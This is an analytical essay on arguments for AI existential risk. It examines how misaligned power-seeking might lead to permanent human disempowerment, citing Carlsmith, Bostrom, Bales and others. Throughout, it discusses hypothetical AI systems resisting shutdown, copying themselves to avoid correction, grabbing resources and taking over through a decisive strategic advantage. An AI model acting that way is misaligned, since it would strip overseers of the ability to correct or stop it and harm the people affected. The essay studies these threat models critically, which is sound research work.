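# How arguments for AI risk get from power-seeking to human disempowerment

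## From some AI systems seeking power to everyone losing it

Since the late 2000s, philosophers and AI researchers have argued that artificial intelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or otherwise. Most of these arguments concern AI agents, which have objectives and a model of the world and use them to make and carry out plans. According to these arguments, some agents will try to gain and keep power in ways their designers did not intend, and humanity could lose control of its future as a result. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the debate by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, describes a small but vocal group who expect human extinction by default, others who think catastrophe is unlikely but worth guarding against, and others who doubt that the risk is even that high.

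Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, uses "power" broadly to mean whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective in a given environment. This includes money, computing capacity, energy, factories, skilled labour and social influence, so a person who opens a savings account gains a little power. It also includes staying switched on, since an agent that has gone offline can do nothing more for its objectives. Carlsmith also suggests thinking of power as the number of options open to an agent, and says "options-seeking" might be less misleading than "power-seeking".

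Many AI failures involve no power-seeking. Carlsmith imagines a system that manages an electrical grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies only one of them during certain storms. This harms the other town but threatens no one else. The system would be seeking power if it hacked into extra computers to plan its routing better, or resisted engineers who tried to take it off the grid. He calls this misaligned power-seeking, meaning that an AI system tries to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend, because of problems with its objectives. It worries him more than other malfunctions because the system would work against the people trying to fix it, whereas something like nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but does not try to spread.

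The usual reason for expecting such behaviour is instrumental convergence, the thesis that power and resources are useful for a wide range of goals, so agents with very different goals have reason to seek them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) quotes a leading statement of the thesis from 2012, in which Nick Bostrom wrote that some things make agents more likely to achieve their goals, for many different goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. The standard list of these things includes self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater cognitive ability, better technology and more resources. For example, Bales and colleagues note that a system built to prove theorems could use money to hire research assistants or rent computers. A rudimentary version of this behaviour appeared when OpenAI trained two teams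 of AI agents to play hide and seek in a simulated space with blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them, and gave neither team any reward for touching the objects. Both teams still learned to take control of the objects, and the hiders learned to lock a ramp away before the seekers could reach it. Carlsmith, who reports the case, cautions that the environment was very simple and that it is unclear how much the agents planned. He also treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that may have exceptions, since training might, for instance, produce systems that never consider plans involving a grab for power.

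### The gap in the inference

Even if all of this is true, it does not follow that humanity loses its power for good. Every large economy has embezzlers. They seek power in the sense above, since money helps with nearly any objective, and they do so in ways their employers did not intend, some of them for years. Yet roughly the same people control the economy as before, because most embezzlers want personal wealth rather than control of the economy, auditors catch many of them, and they do not act together. (Kleptocracies come closest to a counterexample, but there the thieves usually control the state from the start.) From the existence of embezzlers, we can predict losses and a demand for auditors, but very little about who will run the country in fifty years. Carlsmith draws a similar comparison when he likens misaligned behaviour to an employee stealing from the company, as opposed to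 one giving a bad presentation.

Bales (2024) notes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that much of the discussion tries to establish that AI systems might seize vast amounts of power. Concluding that humanity would lose power requires a further claim, which he thinks writers have comparatively neglected. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists "some capable, misaligned AI systems will seek power" and "this will lead to permanent human disempowerment" as two separate claims, each needing its own evidence.

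Bales argues that the claim that humans must lose whatever power AI systems gain, because power is relative, confuses two meanings of the word. Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things, while power-over is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not. If somebody holds illegitimate power over you, you have thereby lost something. But one person's gain in power-to can benefit others. For example, a researcher who finds a cure for cancer gets rich, and the patients gain as well. Instrumental convergence is a thesis about power-to, so it cannot by itself show that humans lose anything.

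Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives an extreme example of power that isn't zero-sum. Some friends are ordering a pizza together, and all are so deferential that if any one of them proposed different toppings, the rest would agree. Each friend then has absolute power over the order without reducing anyone else's. He adds that this changes once people want different things and refuse to defer, because I can then get my way only if you cannot stop me. Bales similarly notes that an agent can gain resources by enlarging the stock, say by inventing a better way to mine, or by taking from a limited one. So AI power-seeking could well disempower humans, but the argument then depends on conflicting aims and scarce resources, which its proponents have to establish.

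Even where the aims conflict, the power-seeking system may fail. Carlsmith calls it a "further question" whether misaligned efforts to gain power succeed, and on what scale. He uses "correction" to mean humans noticing such behaviour and stopping it. A laboratory that sees its system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can shut the system down. A system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world would be much harder to deal with. He thinks correction might well be enough to avert catastrophe, but he doesn't consider this guaranteed.

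### Five ways across

There are obvious respects in which AI systems might not resemble embezzlers. Bales and colleagues mention that they might far exceed humans at the tasks that bring power, that copying software is cheap and so their numbers could grow very large, and that people might hand power to them voluntarily because they are useful. An embezzler is about as clever as the auditor and nobody can run off a million copies of him. If differences of this kind are what turns power-seeking into the permanent loss of human power, an argument has to include a claim to that effect. Call that claim its bridging step. The literature offers five main ones:

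- One system gets so far ahead of everyone else that no rival can stop it, a position that Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage.
- Some arguments assume from the outset a system that is able to take over, which leaves open only whether it would.
- Power-seeking by AI systems grows in aggregate until nearly all humans have lost power, a claim that Carlsmith makes a premise of its own, the fifth of six.
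- Many deployed systems go wrong at the same time because they share a cause, and so overwhelm a society that could have dealt with them one by one.
- Humans pass their functions to competing AI systems little by little, until they have hardly any influence left.

The gradual route differs from the others because it can start without any power-seeking. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a forum post about a paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, quotes their claim that incremental improvements in AI pose a substantial risk "without any coordinated power-seeking". On this route, humans lose influence through competition, as machines become better alternatives to them in almost every social function. It therefore reaches human disempowerment from a different starting point, rather than explaining how power-seeking by some AI systems would lead there. The routes may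 also differ in what humans lose, whether that is their freedom from coercion, their ability to lead decent lives, or their say in where civilisation goes.

### Two tests of how much rests on a step

The weight of a step in an argument, such as the bridging step, is how much of the conclusion is lost if we remove the step and keep the other premises. Two tests help assess it. In the removal test, we delete the step and see what conclusion is left. In the sensitivity test, we treat the step as certain and see how the final probability changes.

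This argument and its numbers are invented. Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true, so the chance that all the premises hold is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.04, or 4%.

| Premise | Probability | What is left if you delete it | Total if you treat it as certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Companies deploy AI agents that plan better than people do | 80% | A 5% chance that humanity loses power if such agents exist, and no view on whether they will | 5% |
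| 2. Some of these agents seek power in ways nobody intended | 50% | An 80% chance of capable agents, and a 10% chance that humanity loses power if some of them seek it | 8% |
| 3. The power-seeking grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 10% | A 40% chance that some agents seek power, and nothing about humanity | 40% |

Premise 3 connects some AI systems seeking power to humanity losing it. Without it, the argument gives a 40% chance of AI systems hacking, stealing or resisting shutdown. That would be bad but, like embezzlement by people, it wouldn't by itself mean that humanity had lost power. Treating premise 3 as certain raises the total probability tenfold, from 4% to 40%. Treating premise 2 as certain only doubles it, and treating premise 1 as certain adds one percentage point.

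In the sensitivity test, treating a premise with probability *p* as certain multiplies the total by 1/*p*. The least likely premise is therefore always the most sensitive, and which premise that is depends on who supplies the numbers. Suppose a more pessimistic reader gives premise 3 a probability of 90% and agrees with the rest. Her total is 36%, and certainty about premise 3 raises it only to 40%. The removal test still has the same result, because without premise 3 her argument also stops at power-seeking. A premise can thus be indispensable to an argument even if becoming certain of it would barely change the estimate of someone who already believes it.

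In a single chain of premises like this one, removing any premise leaves the conclusion unsupported, but an argument with more than one route to its conclusion can lose a route and still support it with a lower probability. Suppose the 10% for premise 3 consists of 7% for one system getting far ahead and 3% for many systems failing together, and that these never happen at once. Without the single-system route, the estimate falls from 4% to 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.03 = 1.2%, a drop of 70%.

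Treating a step as certain holds the other numbers fixed, but in reality they might change. If developers knew that any power-seeking by their agents would end in humanity's permanent loss of power, they would presumably deploy fewer agents and test them more thoroughly, and the 80% and 50% would both fall. The test therefore shows how an argument is built, but it is a poor forecast of what people would do if they learned that the step was true.

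### How many systems, and how much power?

Every step from "some AI systems seek power" to human disempowerment requires specifying how many systems must seek power and how much they must want, which the initial claim leaves open.

Thorstad distinguishes three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often treat as one. The first is that power would help a wide range of agents reach their goals, the second is that a wide range of agents would pursue it, and the third is that they would pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Each is harder to establish than the one before. As an example, he says money would help him with many of his goals, and he hopes to get his monthly pay, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Very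 few people seek control over all of humanity, and he thinks this is partly because most find the prospect unappealing. In his view, the leading arguments do not establish the third claim.

Carlsmith instead attributes human restraint largely to the difficulty of getting power and the rough equality of ability between people, though he allows that ethical constraints matter as well. Most people do not devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, because it isn't worth the effort, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. This example does not show how much ethical constraints matter, because picking up the cheque robs nobody. If embezzlers are held back mainly by difficulty and the risk of getting caught, then an AI agent that could outwit every auditor has little reason to stop once it has stolen enough for a house. If ethical constraints matter more,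 then the AI agent's restraint depends on whether training gives it anything comparable.

Tarsney gives a more formal answer, in which the amount depends on the situation. He models an agent's choices as a branching tree that ends in final outcomes, and counts one position as more powerful than another if it offers every probability distribution over outcomes that the other offers, plus some more. If we know nothing about an agent's final goals except that it maximises expected utility, the average value of the results weighted by their probability, it is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. But in practice, one option rarely offers everything another does and more. An agent that finds most outcomes acceptable will want protection against the few terrible ones, while an agent that finds most outcomes poor will want a better chance at the few good ones. Tarsney proves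 that no ranking by power can predict the likelier choice in every case.

The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, which every such agent would rank at least as high as any other position. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. So instrumental convergence predicts most about an agent with a good chance of getting almost everything, and relatively little about one surrounded by rivals of similar strength, for whom a bid for power is risky and rules out other things it may value. Because whether an agent wants total power depends in part on whether it could get it, anyone multiplying probabilities can't estimate how much power AI systems will seek independently of the bridging step that follows.

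The number of systems matters because even small needs can add up. Bales distinguishes broadly-scoped goals, which extend over long periods and large scales (make as much money as possible, by any means, for ever), from narrowly-scoped ones (advise on this trade within the next minute). A single system with a broad enough goal could have reason to take nearly everything. Systems with narrow goals need little, and he thinks any one of them is unlikely to take much from humans. But if enough of them were outside human control, each taking a little, they might together leave humans without what they need. He sets that possibility aside because working out how so many systems would interact would need a separate paper.

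## What full and permanent human disempowerment means

Whether any of these steps leads to human disempowerment depends on what the term means. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, uses it for something that can happen within a single chat. If someone discusses a public consultation with an assistant and, under its influence, submits a comment that doesn't reflect her values, the study counts her as "situationally disempowered", even though she could still write one that does. In arguments about existential risk, humans end up losing the ability to affect the outcome, so even a comment that reflected her values would change nothing.

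### Three forms of loss

Bales distinguishes three forms of human disempowerment. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will seek and get a great deal of power and will not care about human flourishing, then asks what people would lose.

Domination is illegitimate power over someone. Power over people does not always disempower them. Bales borrows an example from the philosopher Amy Allen, in which an honourable basketball coach decides how the players train and who plays where, but they have agreed to this and it serves their interests. An AI system that ran a city's electricity supply and cut off any district that voted against its goals would dominate the residents. On Philip Pettit's account, the ability to use such power is enough, so a king who could jail you at will dominates you even if he never does. Bales thinks his assumptions lead almost directly to domination of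 this kind, since AI systems in charge of the army and the economy could control people at any time. He concentrates on the harder question of whether they would.

Incapacitation is the loss of people's power to build decent lives, including their power to get food and shelter, form friendships and do things they find meaningful. It can happen without anyone giving orders. For example, people could go hungry if AI systems covered most farmland with solar panels and data centres.

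Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's influence, as a species, over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales uses the term strictly, to mean that neither a democratic process nor a single human dictator has that influence. A tyrant who ruled the world with obedient AI systems would dominate everyone else without disenfranchising humanity, because one human would still be deciding.

Humans could be disenfranchised without suffering either of the other losses. Bales imagines that humanity keeps most of the Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. People on Earth might hold free elections and live well, but they would have no say in the rest of the galaxy, where nearly everything would happen from then on. Most arguments about AI takeover are mainly about disenfranchisement, so "disempowerment" on its own means disenfranchisement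 here.

### Two ways to repair the simple argument

The simple argument is that AI systems will gain power and humans must therefore lose it. This confuses power-to with power-over, so it establishes none of these losses. Bales sees two ways to repair the argument. One could show that AI systems would go on to acquire illegitimate power over people, or that they would deprive people of something while getting or using power-to. The two repairs need different assumptions about what AI systems want and how capable they are.

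### A rich AI system that hires people

An AI system might want power over people for their labour, or to stop them from switching it off or building a rival. Suppose a system makes a fortune on the stock market and uses it to hire people to run its factories and lobby for it. It can now get thousands of people to do things they otherwise wouldn't, without forcing anyone.

On one view that Allen discusses, power over people is domination unless its holder uses it in order to benefit them. The AI system hires people for its own ends, so on this view it dominates them. On another view, power is not domination if people do in fact benefit from it, as well-paid employees might. Bales prefers the first, stricter view, but thinks we must then weigh the harm of domination against the benefits. The stricter view seems too broad. A bakery also hires people for its own ends, and few of us would say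 it dominates its staff, presumably because they can resign or take it to court. Bales also suggests that legitimacy depends partly on whether the holder could use the power against people's interests or without responding to them. That seems a better test of the AI employer. If it owned nearly every business in the country and controlled the courts, its staff would have little protection against it, however well it paid them.

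Employment of this kind could make people's lives better, and it doesn't have to incapacitate anyone. The system could also protect itself without repressing people. It might only need to keep them away from a few dangerous technologies, as governments already do.

If the system's goal is instead broadly scoped, no amount of money is ever enough, and every hour its employees sleep is an hour of lost production. Bales counts caring about tiny changes in the probability of success as part of having a broad scope, so such a system might ban trade unions to remove a one-in-a-million chance of interference. Unlike a system with a narrow goal, it would also have a reason to steer civilisation as a whole, so that everyone's resources serve its goal. Bales regards it as an open empirical question whether AI systems will develop broad goals.

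A narrow goal restrains a system mainly when taking over is difficult or risky. In a footnote, Bales considers a coalition of systems with narrow goals that could easily seize control of civilisation. They might sign a binding contract to take over and use their control to pursue every member's goals, because that is the simplest way for each to get what it wants. Tarsney's result about absolute power supports the same conclusion, since it also holds for agents with modest goals.

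### Neither too weak nor too strong

The argument from power over people also works only if AI systems fall within a certain range of strength, which Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. Systems that are too weak cannot control us, and systems far stronger than us gain little by doing so, because they have little to fear from us and can do the work better themselves.

For example, while the rich employer's robots are clumsy, it needs electricians and has a reason to care what they do. Once the robots improve, it dismisses the electricians and no longer gains anything from having power over them. The electricians may not feel liberated, since they have also lost their wages. Bales notes that AI systems capable enough not to need humans might change the world in ways that carry their own risks, and that they would have one less reason to avoid harming humans.

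If AI capabilities grow fairly continuously, some system will presumably pass through the zone. A sceptic can reply that the zone is empty, because any system capable of controlling humanity would already be too capable to need human work. This objection is strongest if ability is a single quantity, and it probably isn't. Bales mentions that a system might have the abilities it needs to seize power but be weak in other areas, so that it still benefits from human work. A system that was very good at hacking but bad at plumbing would be in the zone. Bales also points out that existing systems can beat humans at a task overall yet fail at it in ways no human would.

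Having more AI systems makes it more likely that at least one is in the middling zone, but this does not determine what happens to us. The strongest systems might decide our fate and ignore the middling ones, or the middling ones might prefer AI labour to ours.

The zone also matters for how long domination would last. A system might control people only while they were useful or dangerous to it. Bales thinks that once it became capable enough that they were neither, it might leave them alone, especially if its goals were narrow.

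### Force or trade

Even inside the zone, a system might do better by paying people than by forcing them. Countries sometimes go to war for what other people produce, but they often buy it instead, partly out of self-interest, because war is expensive even for the winner and the attacker can lose. An AI system that used force would invite retaliation, including attempts to shut it down. Humans would use their own AI systems to fight back, and even inferior ones might reduce the attacker's advantage. If several AI systems were competing for power, humans might also ally with some of them against others. Bales concludes that the case for human disempowerment is most straightforward if force would serve an AI system better than trade, which he thinks is far from inevitable.

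Trade might also keep the peace, because a war would interrupt it. But Bales cites research on countries which found that trade between two of them makes war between them less likely, while trade with many partners can make war more likely, because each country then depends less on any one of the others. He suggests that trade would therefore do most to prevent war in a world with a single advanced AI system. His point about alliances, however, requires several systems, because with only one, humans would have no strong ally. With several, each system would have trading partners other than humans. Humans may well get one of these protections, but they are unlikely to get both in full.

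Peaceful dealings can also shift power. Critics have said this of the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and China's Belt and Road investments, and an AI system could likewise use loans, prices or manipulation to get its way. Bales accepts this, but says that anyone making the argument then has to explain why and how economic relations with AI systems would disempower people. One possible explanation is that an AI system would be like the employer that owns every business in the country, but we would then need to know how it came to own them.

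### Taking what people need

Bales's other repair, which concerns resources, requires much less. An AI system that wants land, energy or minerals doesn't need to control anyone, so it doesn't matter whether humans are useful or threatening to it, and the Goldilocks problem disappears. The system might steal what it wants if theft is easiest, or it might buy it. If the supply is limited, even legal sales could leave people without enough to live on.

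This argument still requires either systems with broad goals or large numbers of systems. An insatiable system might try to acquire everything, and Bales quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that such a system neither loves nor hates you, but you are made of atoms it can use for something else. Many systems with modest goals could have a similar effect, as locusts can strip a region even though each one eats little.

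A system that could take nearly everything might still leave humans something because it cares about them a little. Or humans might have weapons that would survive a first attack and could do severe damage in return, so that taking the Earth would not be worth the risk. Either could lead to the galaxy case, in which humans live well but have lost nearly all their influence on the future.

### How strong an AI does this take?

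Bales lists ten claims on which the case depends. They concern the goals, abilities and numbers of AI systems, how much power we hand them, and the circumstances in which they would act. He doesn't think all ten must be true for radical disempowerment, or that all ten together would guarantee it. But the most radical forms of disempowerment require extremely strong AI empowerment. If systems are vastly more capable than humans and pursue unbounded goals, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky envisage, the case is relatively strong. He finds the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative, and he guesses that AI systems won't seek power insatiably.

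We shouldn't assign each of the ten claims a probability and multiply them, because not all of the claims are necessary and they aren't independent. Broad goals matter less if takeover is easy, as the coalition with the contract shows, and the resource argument works without the Goldilocks zone. Greater AI strength therefore satisfies one condition on the list and makes some of the others less necessary. This doesn't refute Bales, who also treats the strength of AI systems as central, but it means most of the disagreement should be about that strength.

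A different objection is that humans could lose control without AI systems gaining much of it. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, a farmer with an excellent harvest who cannot cook is not in control of his dinner. Similarly, if faulty AI systems disrupted the food supply, people would lose control of something they care about without any AI system gaining control. Chin and colleagues argue that much of the literature assumes that losing control of AI systems leads to losing control of the world, without explaining how.

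This shows that Bales's conditions apply to takeover but not to every kind of disempowerment. He would agree, since he sets aside, for instance, a world that AI has made too complex for people to understand and steer. But the losses that Chin and colleagues describe can be small. They say such losses have existed for a long time, and that people can lose control at one level while keeping it at a higher one. For example, people in a country with a broken food supply can still vote the government out. To argue that such losses would lead to the disempowerment of the species, one would also need to explain how the disruptions spread and why nobody could repair them.

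Some losses also fit poorly into Bales's three forms. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes extreme cases in which machines make most of culture and culture changes too fast for humans to understand or take part in. Manipulation might then override people's own judgement. They could still hold elections and get what they voted for, but they would have been talked into wanting it. Bales mentions that AI systems might shape civilisation through human beliefs and preferences, which he says is not strictly disenfranchisement but raises similar issues.

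### When is a loss permanent?

None of Bales's three definitions specifies how long the loss must last. The Japanese lost power when Allied forces occupied their country in 1945, but they regained sovereignty nearly seven years later.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) count humanity as permanently disempowered only if it has lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and permanently lacks any realistic means of restoring it. Handing decisions to machines or depending on them is not enough if people can still change the arrangement. Failing to recover by some date is not enough either. If AI systems took control in 2040 and still had it in 2100, we would know that humans had not recovered in sixty years, but to call the loss permanent, we would also need to explain why they would remain unable to recover.

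A human tyranny can usually still end, because the tyrant may die, his heirs may quarrel, his guards may change sides, or a foreign army may invade. An AI system need not die of old age, and it might replace the guards with copies of itself. If it also had no foreign rivals, most of the usual ways to end a tyranny would be gone. Jess Riedel is a physicist who wrote *AGI and Lock-in* with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman. According to the online post *What is lock in*, he says that values are locked in if a singleton, a single decision-making agency at the top of the world order, has values that don't change over time. Both conditions matter, because a singleton whose values drifted might one day hand power back, and a system with fixed values might lose power to strong rivals.

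The same post gives a broader definition, under which a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time, so lock-in doesn't require a ruler. If institutions run by many competing AI systems kept excluding humans, and no one, human or AI, could change them, Riedel's definition would not apply, but humanity's exclusion could still be locked in. Arguments about several AI systems therefore need the broader definition, and an explanation of what would keep the arrangement in place without a singleton.

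Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, has claimed that transformative AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he names this as one of the weakest points of his own series of posts and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". No human regime has lasted remotely that long, so the claim has to rest on how AI systems differ from human rulers. One real difference is that AI systems don't die of old age, but they could still malfunction, their copies could come into conflict, or their values could gradually change.

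It is also unclear whether "realistic" in the Sienickis' definition covers unlikely means of recovery. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, describes a global dictatorship that will probably last until humans die out but has about a 1% chance of falling to an uprising. Greaves says that any line between live possibilities and merely theoretical ones has to depend on how probable they are, so it is simplest to say that the dictatorship has a 99% chance of being permanent. The Sienickis likewise distinguish the outcome from our uncertainty about it, and warn that a low estimated chance of recovery does not show that the loss is irreversible.

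The people affected may have no way of knowing whether their disempowerment is permanent. In another of Greaves's cases, a dictatorship has used advanced AI to make itself permanent, but only its inner circle knows. Everyone else still hopes for a successful revolt, which is reasonable given what they know.

The Sienickis split existential risk into two parts. The first is the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe times the chance that an existential outcome follows. The second is the chance of an existential outcome without any catastrophe, as in gradual disempowerment. They point out that the total risk can fall even as one of these probabilities rises. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 possible futures contain a catastrophe, and humanity never recovers in 50 of those. The chance of recovering from a catastrophe is then 75%. If better monitoring prevents 120 of the recoverable catastrophes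 and 10 of the irrecoverable ones, 70 catastrophes remain, 40 of them irrecoverable. The chance of recovery has dropped to 43%, but the risk of permanent loss from catastrophes has fallen from 5% to 4%.

Bales's two arguments also differ on permanence, and the resource argument comes closer to establishing it. A system that dominates humans only for labour or safety has no reason to continue once they are neither useful nor dangerous. A system that takes nearly all the resources leaves people little with which to recover, even if it has stopped paying attention to them.

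### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Human extinction would almost certainly bring disempowerment with it, though Bales allows that humans could still have influence if AI systems carried out a plan they had left behind. Disempowerment doesn't require extinction, because humans could survive and even prosper without any say over the future. But it would make extinction more likely, because many of the people who make decisions today care whether humanity survives, and they would no longer be making those decisions.

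Existential catastrophe is a broader and partly moral notion. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Bostrom's definition covers the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth and the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. Greaves asks what "potential" means. If it means the best future that remains possible, the dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling destroys no potential, because the best future is still possible. She therefore prefers to define an existential catastrophe, roughly, as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future.

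For example, say a free future is worth 100, life under the dictatorship 5 and immediate extinction 0. Before the takeover, we were sure of a free future, so the expected value was 100. Afterwards, it is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100, or about 6. The takeover has destroyed about 94% of the expected value, so it counts as an existential catastrophe whether the threshold is 50% or 90%, the two figures Greaves mentions. Her basic definition does not require a permanent loss, but she notes that adding that condition would keep attention on the cases that worry people in practice.

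On this definition, permanent disempowerment is an existential catastrophe only if the future without human influence would be much worse. Greaves says it need not be. If AI systems replaced us as the dominant beings on Earth and had the intelligence and capacity for well-being that make humans matter, an impartial observer might see no catastrophe. Bales adds that if humans and AI systems lived together in one society, and the AI systems had moral status and outnumbered us, it might even be just for them to have most of the influence. He does not think it follows that we should want to create such a society.

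Tarsney gives three reasons why a superhuman AI agent's pursuit of power might be catastrophic for humanity. Losing power might be a catastrophe in itself. The agent might go on to achieve terrible goals, such as turning the solar system into paperclips. Or it might do terrible things to get or keep power, such as killing or enslaving us. If losing power is itself a catastrophe, then the galaxy case is a catastrophe however well the AI systems behave. Otherwise, it depends on what they do with the galaxy.

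The table shows whether each of five cases counts as disempowerment in Bales's strict sense and as an existential catastrophe under Greaves's definition, assuming, as Greaves does, that early extinction would be enormously bad.

| Case | Are humans extinct? | Is humanity permanently disempowered? | Is it an existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An asteroid kills everyone next year | Yes | Yes | Yes |
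| A human dictator uses AI to rule a miserable world for ever | No | No, one human still decides | Yes |
| AI systems seize control, and people win it back after thirty years | No | No | Probably not, unless the damage lasts |
| Humans keep the Earth, and AI systems with good lives settle the galaxy | No | Yes, almost entirely | Probably not |
| Humans keep the Earth, and AI systems fill the galaxy with paperclips | No | Yes, almost entirely | Yes |

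Humans have the same power in the last two cases. An argument that gets as far as permanent human disempowerment therefore also needs the premise that the AI systems in charge would create little of value before it can conclude that there would be an existential catastrophe. Expecting the systems to have no concern for human flourishing is a reason to accept that premise, but not a conclusive one, because the systems might still care about one another.

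## One system far ahead of all others: decisive strategic advantage

If one AI system became so strong that nobody could resist it, permanent disempowerment would be easy to explain. Humans couldn't switch it off, no rival could overthrow it, and its goals would determine what happened to the rest of the galaxy. The best-known argument of this kind is in *Superintelligence* (2014), where Bostrom asks whether one project could get so far ahead of its competitors that it gained a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". He considers this a serious possibility, and thinks a superintelligent system with that advantage would probably form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the global level.

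Reconstructed as premises, the argument is:

1. Machines reach roughly human-level general intelligence and then go far beyond it.
2. This takes so little time, compared with the gaps between competing projects, that the first project ends up far ahead of the others.
3. That lead gives the project, or the system it has built, a decisive strategic advantage.
4. The system uses the advantage to form a singleton.
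5. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis), so we can't assume that the singleton cares about people.
6. Because of instrumental convergence, the singleton has reason to acquire resources without limit, including the ones people need to live.

Premises 1 to 4 make up the bridging step, and 5 and 6 explain why humans would fare badly afterwards. Bostrom words the conclusion more cautiously than the list might suggest, saying that the first superintelligence may be able to shape the future and could easily have goals unlike ours.

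A system with a decisive strategic advantage could achieve complete world domination, so people couldn't stop or correct it even if they noticed what it was doing. The main difficulty for the argument is therefore showing that any system would ever gain such an advantage.

### How fast machines might improve

Bostrom uses "takeoff" to mean the climb from human-level machine intelligence to a level far above the combined abilities of present-day humanity. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, which leaves time for little more than an emergency response prepared beforehand. A moderate one lasts months or years, long enough for protests and power struggles but too short to build new treaties or security systems. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, so governments could try one policy after another. Bostrom concedes that no change of this size has happened at fast or moderate speed,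 but he expects a takeoff to be explosive if it happens at all.

His reason is a simple relation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled design effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, human engineers supply nearly all the effort. At some point, which Bostrom calls the crossover, the system itself begins to supply most of it. From then on, each improvement to the system increases the effort available to improve it further.

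Bostrom calls the relation merely qualitative, since nobody has specified how to measure its terms, but it can still be worked through under different assumptions. Suppose that after the crossover the effort equals *cI*, where *I* is the system's intelligence and *c* is a constant, and that recalcitrance is a constant *R*. Intelligence then grows exponentially, at the rate (*c*/*R*) × *I*, and doubles in a time of about 0.69 × *R*/*c*. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to intelligence, because engineers find the easy improvements first, the two effects cancel out and intelligence grows by the same amount every month. If recalcitrance falls, each doubling takes less time than the one before. So people who disagree about takeoff speed are largely disagreeing about recalcitrance at and above the human level.

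Bostrom expects the difficulty of further progress to be low near human-level AI. He compares research to a jigsaw puzzle, which gets harder after the corners and edges but easier again near the end. For example, copying a human brain into a computer would require enormous advances in scanning, but after that, improving the copy would mostly involve changing software. The people working on an AI project might similarly be one idea away from success without knowing it. A participant in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a discussion thread for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, adds that when a new AI technique appears, there is often many times more hardware available than it needs.

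A simulation in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) points the other way. It compares an ordinary agent with a superintelligent one on the same tasks. When the tasks were easy, the superintelligent agent was only 1.8 times as fast, because even an agent choosing at random soon found something productive to do. In a noisier version, it was 7.5 times as fast, but only because the ordinary agent wasted time on unproductive hypotheses and slowed from roughly 22 steps to roughly 98. The superintelligent agent itself took 13 steps instead of 12. The paper concludes that arguments for a fast takeoff need both a large multiplier and a short absolute timescale, and that the uncertainty that makes intelligence useful also limits what it can achieve.

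The simulated superintelligence could predict the results of untested hypotheses perfectly, so a real one would presumably do worse. But a fixed set of tasks cannot show what happens when a system improves its own ability to improve. And at 7.5 times the ordinary speed, a laboratory would do a year's research in seven weeks. The result is better evidence against takeoffs that last days than against ones that last months.

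### How far ahead the front-runner might be

A six-month takeoff is quick if the nearest competitor is two years behind and slow if that competitor is one week behind. To find out how large such gaps usually are, Bostrom looks at six technologies that mattered to the United States and the Soviet Union for military or symbolic reasons.

| Technology | First | Second | Approximate gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
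| Fission bomb | United States | Soviet Union | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States | Soviet Union | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | United States | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | United States | 1 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | United States | Soviet Union | 4 |
| Missile with several independently targeted warheads | United States | Soviet Union | 60 |

All six gaps are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. Bostrom infers that in a fast takeoff, the first project would almost certainly finish its takeoff before another began. In a slow takeoff, several projects would probably be taking off at once, and in a moderate takeoff either could happen.

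Bombs and rockets need factories, so they may be a poor guide to AI. Software is easier to copy, but its underlying ideas can be easier to hide. For example, academics published two central ideas of modern cryptography in 1976 and 1978, but a British government security group had secretly known them since the early 1970s. Bostrom also notes, however, that gaps between leaders and followers have tended to shrink over history. China kept the secret of silk for over two thousand years, whereas the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb within about four years of the Americans. Spying often helped whoever was behind.

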